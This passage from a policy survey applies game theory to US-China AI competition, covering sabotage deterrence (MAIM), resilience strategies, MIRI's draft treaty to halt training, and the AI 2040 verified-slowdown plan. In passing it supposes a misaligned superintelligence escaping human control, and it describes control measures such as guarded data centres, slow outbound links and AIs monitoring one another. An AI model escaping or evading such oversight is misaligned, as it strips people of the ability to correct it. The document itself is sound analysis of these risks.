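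A more violent attack by the rival hurts the leader more but also invites retaliation. If the resulting conflict harms both states equally, that harm must be great enough to deter the leader and small enough for the rival to accept. This is possible only if sabotage works more than a third of the time.

The rival may also be able to race. In the prisoner's dilemma from the worked model, a mutual race is worth 0.2 to each state. Sabotage with an even chance of success is worth 0.2 − *K*, so a rival that can still compete would rather race, however small *K* is. This suggests that the threat is most believable from a state that can't catch up. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, and that China might refrain if it expected to follow closely behind.

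When sabotage lowers the rival's own payoff too much, the game resembles chicken. Suppose sabotage works half the time and attempting it takes 0.5 off each side's payoff. If the leader races and the rival attempts sabotage, the leader gets 0.15 and the rival −0.3, the worst result for both. The leader would stop if it were sure of sabotage, but the rival would not attempt sabotage if it were sure the leader would keep racing. The leader has the advantage of moving first, so the rival would have to commit itself to sabotage beforehand. Without such a commitment, MAIM works only if sabotage harms the rival so little that it would still want to carry it out once the leader raced.

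### Whether rivals would carry out the threat

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state could sabotage a rival's AI project at an acceptable risk. The United States could threaten massive retaliation, and its 2018 nuclear posture review already allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney add that governments regard training AI as normal business and bombing data centres as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms change with circumstances, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

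Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over "ostensibly harmless activity", especially while many policymakers think of superintelligence as science fiction. They add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state would be more likely to take such a risk if its rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The threat would then be most credible near the end of a race, when a state would have the least time to act on it.

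Delaney roughly estimates the likelihood of the prediction, with China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China expected this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. Delaney notes that the steps affect one another, since China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to escalate.

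If the leader would lose no more from sabotage than from halting voluntarily, it has no reason to halt. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make this objection, which amounts to setting *L* close to zero, in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, might choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. But these are benefits of slowing a racer down, a more modest aim than deterring it. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would keep racing against such a strong response, but this assumes that the state would lose much more than its lead.

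### Hidden progress and vague red lines

Radar can detect a missile, but a rival may not notice AI progress if the work is done in a hidden data centre or spread over many sites. Even if the project is in plain view, outsiders may misjudge what its AI can do. Wildeford and Delaney also expect the leader to advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. They see no clear threshold, or red line, in AI development that would provoke sabotage.

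Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line. David Abecassis objected, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it taking months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if necessary. But companies hand research over to AI gradually, so rivals could dispute whether a rule against "fully autonomous" research covered a project in which a few people still approved the AI's plans.

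Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that red lines can be vague and still work. American generals have suggested that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tried to find out where the limit lies. Wildeford and Delaney cite much the same threat as a reason China might not dare to sabotage American AI. If vague threats work as well as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, they deter attacks on the leader's data centres as well as attempts to upset the balance of power.

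False alarms are a separate problem. If sabotage has an even chance of success and the rival is only half sure that the leader is racing, the largest loss the rival should accept to attempt sabotage falls from 0.3 to 0.15. False alarms also weaken the leader's reason to hold back, because restraint no longer guarantees safety. If the rival detects four out of five races but also sabotages one in five leaders that are holding back, the leader's loss from sabotage must exceed 0.3, instead of 0.15, for restraint to be worthwhile.

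Rehman and colleagues feared that intense mutual surveillance, with little certainty about what the other side was doing, would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM would at least add inspections and agreed steps. That comparison is fair if states would attack each other anyway in a race without MAIM. But if most governments would otherwise ignore a rival's AI project, teaching them to see it as a threat to their survival could create a new danger.

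### What sabotage would destroy, and when

An attack on a building does not destroy researchers' knowledge or copies of their AI stored elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the victim could rebuild its data centres or train its models at other sites. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

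Hendrycks and Khoja's case depends on the sabotaged equipment being expensive and slow to replace. The disagreement is partly about how much sabotage has to achieve. A six-month delay would meet Delaney's standard, and it might be enough for a rival six months behind. But the leader could then start again, and the rival would have to repeat the sabotage, incurring *K* each time. A rival willing to accept a *K* of 0.2 once might not accept it twice for the same result.

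Sabotage may also become less likely to succeed as the leader's AI improves, because better AI could help defend the project. Suppose sabotage costs the rival 0.2 and has a 50% chance of working today but only a 20% chance next year. It is worth attempting now, when the limit is 0.3, but not next year, when the limit will be 0.12. The rival then has a reason to strike early, on weaker evidence, and the leader has a reason to hurry through the period when sabotage is still worthwhile. Mazarr thinks a fast enough leader would in effect have a veto over its rival's threat.

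Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, whereas a race speeds them up. But if AI projects became resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they call dangerously unstable. Without the lower steps of the escalation ladder, a rival would have to choose between an attack with severe consequences and no attack at all. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want AI projects to stay vulnerable, although each government would prefer that only the other side's projects were.

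### Sabotage without deterrence

Root reaches a less hopeful conclusion in his June 2026 paper for RAND. He models the United States and China in a series of games, beginning with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each country adopts a policy of sabotaging the other.

Under MAIM, a state sabotages its rival only if the rival makes a bid for dominance, so a state can protect itself by holding back. In Root's first game, sabotage is instead how a country defects from cooperation, and each country sabotages the other regardless of what the other does. Holding back therefore gives no protection, so the threat of sabotage deters neither country. The sequence above has the same limit. If the rival would sabotage the leader in any case, the leader suffers *L* whether it races or not, and might as well race.

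Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, each of which strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the situation less stable. In the repeated game of Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, fear of losing future cooperation could sustain restraint. Only Root's last model, in which shared dangers build up over time, leaves room for cooperation, in this case on nonproliferation.

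Hendrycks and colleagues also expect unstructured sabotage if governments do nothing to regulate it, so his results don't refute them. But the results imply that the rules for sparing a restrained rival matter as much as the ability to attack one that races. A government would need to know what counts as restraint, and to believe that its rival could recognise that restraint and would then leave its projects alone.

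### Restraint and resilience

Michael Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, proposes a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and faster in some fields than in others. New discoveries will need testing, and factories will need time to make new products, so no country would suddenly be able to dominate the rest. He is more worried about a growing number of separate dangers that bombing a rival's data centres would not remove, such as a terrorist making a new pathogen or an AI system causing harm by itself.

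His strategy has four parts:

- **Restraint and reassurance:** The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and cooperate on dangers that both fear.
- **Awareness:** The United States gathers better intelligence on foreign AI progress and on signs of misuse or loss of control.
- **Staying even:** It keeps investing so that it never falls decisively behind.
- **Resilience:** It disperses, hides and defends its AI infrastructure, and prepares society for attacks and breakdowns.

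Resilience is central to the plan. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which made a first strike pointless, whereas MAIM relies on a constant threat to strike first.

The worked game shows how his plan would discourage sabotage. If a more resilient society made losing the race less harmful, S might rise from −0.1 to 0.3. When sabotage has an even chance of success, this reduces the largest loss a rival should accept to attempt it from 0.3 to 0.1. If dispersing the data centres also cuts the chance of success to one in five, the limit falls to 0.04, and sabotage is hardly ever worthwhile.

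But the same protection makes it safer to race. With T still at 0.8, the leader would hold back only if its loss from sabotage exceeded 0.24. This matters little if Mazarr is right about gradual progress, because racing alone would then bring much less than 0.8. But if a recursion did produce a sudden lead, his measures would have removed the rival's means of stopping it. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily defended race would cause panic and uncontrolled escalation.

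The dispute therefore depends largely on how fast AI will improve once it does most of the research. Gradual progress would give a rival time to find countermeasures, though ten years of steadily better sensors could still expose its submarines. Mazarr accepts that beliefs matter as much as the facts, and that leaders who expected a sudden change might act rashly, but so far he sees little sign of such fears in either country.

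A difficulty with Mazarr's plan is that investing enough to be sure of staying even can look like trying to get ahead. He concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to work, so each would have to be reassured largely by what it could see the other doing. Yet he also recommends hiding parts of the American AI infrastructure, which would let China see less of what the United States is doing.

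Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience and better ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces. They want the United States to be able to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it. This resilience could make a rival's success easier to survive but would give researchers no extra time to learn how to control a superintelligence.

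## Proposals to halt AI development by treaty

Supporters of a treaty to halt AI development want to give safety researchers more time. The most detailed proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Its researchers expect that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would escape human control and probably cause extinction. In May 2025 Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher compared four possible futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. That November they and two colleagues published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

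### Four scenarios

Barnett and Scher rate each scenario for four dangers. "Lock-in" means that a harmful regime, such as a worldwide dictatorship, becomes permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

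Light-Touch resembles the world of 2025, in which companies led AI development and governments rarely intervened. Barnett and Scher expect the companies to race each other, foreign spies to steal their models, and dangerous capabilities to reach terrorists. They think some weapons, especially biological ones, will be much easier to use than to stop, which weakens some people's hope that better defences will keep pace with these threats. They also doubt governments will stay out once AI affects national security.

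Barnett and Scher list seven ways the US National Project, Aschenbrenner's plan, could fail: the American lead is too small, dangerous AI spreads, war breaks out, progress hits a technical limit, the AI is misaligned, the AI yields no decisive advantage, or the government abuses or cannot use its new power. The project has to avoid all seven. If, for illustration, each had an independent 10% chance of happening, the project would succeed less than half the time.

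Threat of Sabotage resembles MAIM. It requires each state to detect and disrupt a rival's project within the "breakout time", the time the rival needs to build dangerous AI once it starts trying. States could lengthen that time by dismantling data centres and make rival projects easier to detect by admitting inspectors, but they would then be close to a negotiated halt. Even if they stopped fearing each other, they might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons.

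In the scenario that Barnett and Scher favour, governments first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology needed to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. A government could support building the switch without having decided to use it, perhaps because it worries more about terrorism than about extinction. A halt might begin with an emergency response to a dangerous AI, followed by a pause of months or years and then a moratorium that could last decades. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the paper, this scenario is the only one without an unacceptably high risk of catastrophe.

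The ratings are not entirely a fair comparison. Barnett and Scher appear to rate a halt that works, and they list the difficulty of achieving one separately, while their ratings for the national project reflect the many ways it could go wrong. The ranking also depends on their belief that alignment is very hard. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin and colleagues, 2024) reaches a more mixed verdict, that a global moratorium may be necessary if alignment is very hard or superintelligence is very near, but is the least viable of the strategies compared.

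### What the draft treaty requires

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. Other countries could join the treaty but would have no vote unless the Council admitted them as members. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

The treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train an AI:

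| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The drafters would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit the computation used in training instead. They set the ban slightly below the amount used for strong models as of August 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models.

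Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and keep it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Inspectors would use cameras, power readings and repeat runs of declared work to check what the chips were doing, and owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

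The treaty would restrict research that makes training much more efficient, allows it to be spread across many small sites, or improves AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and work inside high-risk organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential.

The United States and China would rely on their own spies and satellites, as well as the treaty's inspectors, to find hidden projects. Whistleblowers could claim asylum. The Council could order up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours.

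Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. A member could take "protective actions" if there was credible evidence that any country, inside or outside the treaty, was trying to build superintelligence. The member would normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, then sabotage by hacking or seizure of chips, with airstrikes as a last resort. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would still face protective actions if it tried to build superintelligence.

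These rules are weakest between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The Council needs consensus to order a surprise inspection or declare a violation, so either country could veto an inspection of itself. A veto would look suspicious, and the other government would still have its own intelligence, but that government would have to act alone. The treaty would then depend on the same threat of sabotage that Wildeford and Delaney doubt a state would carry out against a nuclear power. Russia would pose the same problem if it refused to join. The proposal's precedents for military action are strikes on Iran and Iraq, neither of which had nuclear weapons.

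### How sure each side must be

The drafters call a race to superintelligence "lose-lose" and describe the incentive to cheat as illusory. They thus treat the race as an assurance game, in which each government prefers a joint halt to winning alone and would race only if it feared the other would. Barnett and Scher state the underlying premise that a misaligned superintelligence would cause extinction whether America or China built it.

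Preferring a joint halt is not enough if the rival might race. Let *q* be the chance that the rival restrains. (In the discussion of *AI 2027*, *q* was the risk from Agent-4.) In Katzke and Futerman's stag hunt example, that chance had to exceed one in nine. For any assurance game, the same comparison of average payoffs favours restraint when *q*(R − T) is greater than (1 − *q*)(P − S), which gives a threshold of

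*q* = (P − S)/((R − T) + (P − S)).

In the worked model's assurance game, R is 0.5, T is 0.4, P is −0.1 and S is −0.3. A state gains 0.1 (R − T) by holding back if its rival does too, and loses 0.2 (P − S) by holding back if its rival races. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if the chance that the rival will hold back is above 0.2/(0.1 + 0.2), or two thirds. An American or Chinese government that put the chance of the other's restraint at 60% would race, even though it wanted a halt.

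The more leaders fear catastrophe, the less confident they need to be that the other side will also halt. If both governments put the risk of catastrophe at 90%, however many states race, each needs only a 4% chance that the other will hold back to justify halting. Leaders as pessimistic as MIRI's researchers would therefore need hardly any inspectors. Verification matters most for leaders who are worried enough to want a halt but still think they might survive a race.

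Chip registers, inspections and whistleblowers make each government surer that the other is holding back. Other parts of the treaty change the payoffs. Protective actions lower T, as does the requirement to give up chips on withdrawal. Continued use of existing AI raises R. Early detection also raises S, because a government that learns of cheating in time can respond before it loses. These changes make a treaty easier to sustain:

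| Case | T | S | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game without a treaty | 0.4 | −0.3 | 67% |
| Early warning of cheating | 0.4 | −0.2 | 50% |
| Penalties for cheating | 0.2 | −0.3 | 40% |
| Both | 0.2 | −0.2 | 25% |

### Leaders who doubt the danger

If a government prefers winning alone to a joint halt, it will not hold back even if it trusts its rival to do so. The drafters accept that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should change this, since the nuclear industry and others guard against risks hundreds of times smaller.

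In the worked model, though, a 10% risk of extinction deters only leaders who regard extinction as far worse than defeat. If the gap between losing and extinction is nine times the gap between winning and losing, T falls to zero, and each government needs to be only 47% sure that the other will comply. A president who thinks subjection to China would be nearly as bad as extinction could believe the 10% estimate and still race.

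The treaty has to rely on penalties to restrain such leaders. If T is 0.8 and a government whose cheating is discovered in time ends up with zero, as if it had lost, then cheating has a lower expected value than restraint only when the chance of discovery is above 37.5%. The drafters made the threat of force explicit partly to deter leaders who wrongly think that a hastily built superintelligence would benefit them. But a leader who thinks the danger is small may also doubt that anyone would risk a war over it.

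### Hidden projects

The drafters think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They estimate that 1,000 hidden H100s could complete a banned training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, and one of 10²⁶ in just over three years. They do not expect a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and 2025 algorithms to be dangerous, so a violator would need either the larger run or better algorithms to build a dangerous one.

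Military and intelligence agencies could be the hardest places to check. The draft allows less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites, because governments would otherwise be unlikely to sign. The drafters' main answer to the risk of secret projects there is that such projects need people as well as chips, and some of those people may fear superintelligence enough to report them.

The drafters also considered destroying the chips. Without chips or the factories that make them, a country might take a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence, leaving others plenty of time to intervene. The drafters chose to keep the chips so that people could still use existing AI, but they concede this may not be the best balance.

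A treaty could also collapse without any cheating. The drafters acknowledge that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a rival's covert project against the risk of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. In the assurance game above, a leader ends the treaty and builds once confidence in the other side falls below two thirds, even if the suspicion is mistaken.

### When small computers are enough

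Limits on computing power weaken as algorithms improve. The drafters cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, an AI that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²², which 16 unregistered H100s could perform in a week. After a decade, a model that now requires 100,000 H100s would need two. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the drafters consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

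This is why the drafters want to restrict research, though they dislike the measure. If the restrictions slowed improvement to 20% a year, the same hundredfold saving would take about 25 years instead of four. But progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the operations needed by a factor of about seven. A few researchers with ordinary computers might also find an approach that needs far less computing power than current AI, and the drafters admit that such a group would be harder to detect than a large project.

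Existing AI may be able to do some of this research. In August 2025, the drafters thought it was not obviously good enough to matter, so they focused on preventing new training. AI has since taken on a growing share of research at the leading companies. A treaty signed now would therefore need closer checks on how people use existing models, which the drafters expect to be more intrusive and less reliable. Barnett and Scher suggest that states might have to delete their most capable AIs, but see no easy way to prove that no copies remain.

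### A halt that lasts for decades

Small yearly risks add up over a long halt. If there is a 2% chance each year that one side starts a covert project that succeeds, the chance that this has not happened falls to two thirds after about 20 years. With a 5% yearly chance, this takes only eight years. A government that reviews the treaty every year may still discover a successful project too late.

Barnett and Scher say a halt would have to be stronger than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to survive changes in domestic politics. A new president who puts the risk at 5% instead of 30% could turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, even if the technology and China's behaviour stayed the same.

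The costs of waiting may grow too. The drafters concede that a halt would:

- forgo some benefits of more capable AI
- give up the American lead
- hurt the AI industry and financial markets
- risk exposing secrets to inspectors
- give governments powers that they could abuse

They think that superintelligence controlled by perhaps one to ten people would threaten freedom more than the treaty would. But the other costs reduce R, the value of a joint halt. If R falls from 0.5 to 0.45, the confidence a government needs that its rival will halt rises from 67% to 80%. At 0.4, a joint halt is worth no more than winning alone, and a government would have to be certain that its rival would halt just to be indifferent between halting and racing.

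The drafters reply that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that leaders could always end a long halt early. Before it ended, they would want alignment researchers to have been solving problems for years, among other conditions. They do not expect AI to do this work quickly, because any AI capable enough to solve the alignment problem may be too capable to trust.

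### From competition to signature

The drafters say least about why two competing governments would sign. They offer one sequence, which they call hypothetical. The American and Chinese leaders first declare that they will not use AI for certain purposes, or be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Their governments start to track chips and fund research on verification. They next set up secure lines between senior officials and yearly confidential reports on powerful AI systems and the location of data centres. Stronger measures then build up to the full treaty.

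Governments could take the early steps whichever game they were playing. Chip tracking helps a country that wants to win the race enforce its export controls, and a hotline reduces the risk of accidental war, which neither side wants. Success at this stage would therefore not show that either government preferred a halt. The decisive step is for both to agree to stop training their best models, which the drafters think leaders would find the political will to do if they understood the danger. Open letters and bills calling for a ban show that some people already want one, but not that either government does.

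A frightening incident might change leaders' minds if it were serious enough to persuade both governments but mild enough for people to survive it and regain control. Barnett and Scher note that evidence that convinces some people often fails to convince others. If Beijing alone took the warning seriously, Washington would still race. Washington may also be harder to persuade, because a halt would mean giving up its lead. In the earlier example of a long American lead, the United States preferred racing to even a perfectly enforced halt.

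Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States could stop first, to show that it was serious and to gain time for talks. A government set on winning would be unlikely to do this. But the drafters estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause began. Registering the chips would take up to 120 days of that, which could leave only about two months to negotiate the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START nuclear treaty in 1991.

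If a treaty took effect only once both governments had signed, neither would have to stop alone. But the prospect of such a treaty could encourage cheating in advance, because a government that expects to register its chips has a reason to hide some first. The drafters therefore want governments to avoid building secret data centres now. They also warn that verification will become harder the longer the world waits. If the two governments spent two years building trust before signing, and algorithms kept improving at the rate the drafters cite, a hidden project would then need only a ninth of the computing power it would have needed at the start.

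## The verified slowdown in AI 2040

MIRI's draft treaty would stop developers from training stronger AI. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would let AI keep improving, but at roughly the pace of recent decades and in full view of rival governments. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without a US-China deal.

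Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that in the story America makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and tries to thwart America when that serves those interests. The story is therefore a better test of whether Beijing would accept a deal than of whether Washington would offer one. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who heads the group, said in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the United States, being ahead, is probably less likely than China to want a deal.

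### Five plans for 2029

In AI 2040, AI dominates the 2028 American election, and the next president can choose from five plans. The last column of the table is an inference from what each plan assumes.

| Plan | What the United States does | Game it supposes |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | Agrees with China to develop AI slowly and openly | Prisoner's dilemma that checks and penalties can change |
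| B: sabotage | Slows down a little and attacks Chinese AI projects | Prisoner's dilemma with sabotage added |
| C: burn the lead | Slows down by no more than its lead over China | Prisoner's dilemma, or deadlock if the lead is long |
| D: race | Lets companies automate AI research as fast as they can | Prisoner's dilemma or deadlock |
| S: shutdown | Agrees with China to train no new AI | Assurance game |

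Plan D gives safety researchers no extra time. Plan C gives them a few months, since a longer delay would let China win. Plan B is meant to gain more time by setting China back. Unlike MAIM, it targets a rival even if that rival shows restraint.

Each of these three plans has a short scenario in which talks with China fail. Kokotajlo attributes each failure to Washington's refusal to let Beijing verify American compliance. China would have to sign without knowing whether it would get mutual restraint (R) or end up holding back alone (S). An American government that would rather keep its secrets than have a working deal is playing a deadlock game, even if its officials blame Chinese cheating.

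Plan S lets people keep using existing AI and build more data centres to run it. It assumes that both governments will continue to prefer a halt for decades. Kokotajlo mainly objects that the halt would probably break down eventually, and development would then resume at full speed. He might switch to Plan S if he came to believe governments could keep such deals for decades.

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, a reader suggested making a collapse less dangerous by destroying chip factories and the machines that equip them. The reader thought the industry would need 10 to 20 years to recover. Someone on the plan's side replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make hidden projects more dangerous. A project with 100,000 hidden chips could eventually overtake a world that had stopped, but gains little on open projects that keep improving.

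### The deal and the Consortium

The deal begins by establishing who has which chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can post inspectors there and restrict sales to licensed customers. They trace older chips through sales records and move them to data centres that the other side can inspect. Alexander reports that the project estimates the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips.

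Training stops for about six months in 2029 while engineers install monitoring equipment. Data centres that serve customers stay open, with devices that prevent large training runs. Kokotajlo expects the first equipment to cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring to add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. He says a deal could start without the equipment, because inspectors could switch the chips off and check by touch that they were cold. But the world would lose the use of those chips during a crash programme of 6 to 18 months.

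Declaring the chips lowers T, the payoff from racing alone, because a government that cheats can use only the chips it has hidden. It raises S, the payoff from slowing down while the other side races, because the government that slowed down would fall behind gradually and might notice in time. The effect on confidence depends on whether each government can account for its own chips. Smuggling could leave China unable to say where some of its chips were, and so unable to prove its good faith even if it wanted a deal. Kokotajlo would therefore either enforce American export controls properly or repeal them.

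Four principles govern development after the pause:

- **Buying time:** Companies may improve their AI but may not set off an intelligence explosion.
- **Total research transparency:** Training data centres publish their activity, including the methods used to align AI. Customers' conversations stay private, and companies keep their models' weights secret.
- **Broad diffusion:** Companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, so nobody has a monopoly.
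- **Reversibility:** If the deal collapses, governments destroy the computing power added since it began.

Without an intelligence explosion, a company six months ahead stays about six months ahead and cannot turn that lead into world domination. Falling behind is then less dangerous, which raises S, and getting ahead is less rewarding, which lowers T. Publication lowers T further by passing each advance on to competitors. It also raises confidence, because rivals would see published logs immediately, whereas an auditor who came once a month would leave a company a month in which to cheat.

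In exchange, the United States gives up its lead in algorithms but keeps its lead in computing power, which the deal locks in. Kokotajlo doubts that the concession is large, since he assumes Chinese spies already get most of the algorithms.

The plan in *AI 2040* is for AI to improve mainly through extra computing power rather than better algorithms, because governments can destroy computing power but nobody can uninvent an algorithm. *AI 2040* predicts that publishing research would help slow algorithmic progress, since a company has less reason to pay for research that its competitors can copy. But publication also attracts researchers, who like to share their work. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists Romeo Dean among the six authors. According to a reader in the launch discussion, he accepted on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithms would have to come from regulation.

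Over a year or two the agreement grows into the Consortium, which includes most major countries. Each country regulates its own companies, and the United States and China together raise a shared limit on AI's abilities. Smaller members follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. A wider membership leaves fewer places to hide a project and brings in the countries that supply parts for chips, but it also means more governments can object.

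### From the pause of 2035 to superintelligence

By about 2035, AI matches the best human experts in almost every profession, and the Consortium pauses there. According to AI 2040, people could still control such AI even if it were not fully aligned. The AI runs in guarded data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor it and report anything suspicious to people. Meanwhile, billions of copies of the AI work on the alignment problem.

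The world economy still grows rapidly during the slowdown, by about 85% in 2032–33, and governments later limit growth to one doubling a year. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37, and a "citizens' dividend" supports the rest.

This growth raises R because each year of the deal makes both countries richer and gives them more to lose. Uneven growth would undermine the deal. In Alexander's example, if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the American economy would become nine times larger relative to the Chinese one within ten years. China could then lose its independence even if nobody built superintelligence. The Consortium therefore confines the fastest growth to special economic zones under joint monitoring.

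The pause also comes when cheating is most tempting. A country with expert-level AI and far more chips than in 2029 might be very close to superintelligence, so T is high unless someone can stop it. *AI 2040* expects reliable lie detectors to help from 2037. Anyone who wanted to cheat would then need an excuse for refusing to prove their innocence, according to the plan as quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*. But lie detectors that arrive in 2037 cannot hold the deal together for its first eight years, and Bayesian Investor, a blog, objects that AI's ability to enforce agreements will still be weak when the plan needs it.

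In 2040 the governments decide that their AIs are fully aligned and give them the final say over nuclear weapons, while people continue to make ordinary policy. The AIs then develop superintelligence. If both governments are right to trust their AIs, neither country can conquer the other, and the situation is no longer a simple game between two states. The risk is that they are wrong and have armed an AI that nobody can control.

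The date is flexible. Kokotajlo would extend the pause if alignment remained unsolved, and Alexander would wait until 2100 if the aligned AIs in charge of the weapons advised it.

### Why a hidden project would fall behind

AI 2040 imagines the Chinese Communist Party hiding a project beneath a hydroelectric power station. The project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, each with the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses half of them for AI research, so the open projects have 200 times as much computing power for research as the hidden one. Even if a single project gathered the 1.5% of the world's chips that inspectors might miss, it would have only about 3 million.

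A reader of this branch worked out that the hidden project would reach expert-level AI in about 2043 and superintelligence in 2044, and was baffled because the leading companies were only about a year from superintelligence in 2029. The AI Futures Project answered that progress depends heavily on computing power. If it depended on computing power alone, the hidden project would need 200 years to do what the open projects do in one, but stolen and published ideas shorten that a great deal.

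These dates leave a margin of about four years, which limits how long the 2035 pause can safely last. If alignment took until 2045, a hidden project on this schedule would already have won. Kokotajlo says the open projects could speed up enough to stay ahead, but then they could not wait as long as alignment required. The authors also say that lie detectors and better monitoring would have ruled out a hidden project by 2040.

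The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project would stay hidden and move fast enough to win at less than 10% in this scenario, and concludes that it would not be worth starting. A low chance of success is not quite enough for that conclusion. Take the payoffs from the worked model's prisoner's dilemma, and suppose that a hidden project has a 10% chance of winning and otherwise leaves the deal intact:

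| | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open race | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Hidden projects, no penalty | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.44 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Hidden projects, average penalty of 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 | Harmony |

Verification makes the stakes much smaller. A government whose rival cheats loses 0.06 on average, compared with 0.6 in an open race. But a government still gains 0.03 by cheating, so each side would start a hidden project if discovery carried no penalty. If the average penalty for cheating exceeded 0.03, restraint would be the best choice whatever the other side did. If half of all hidden projects were discovered, the penalty for being caught would need to exceed only 0.06.

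A reader of the project's blog objected that China would gain from the deal even if its hidden project failed, because the deal would slow America down. The penalty matters here too, because without a penalty for getting caught, China would do better to sign and cheat than to sign and comply.

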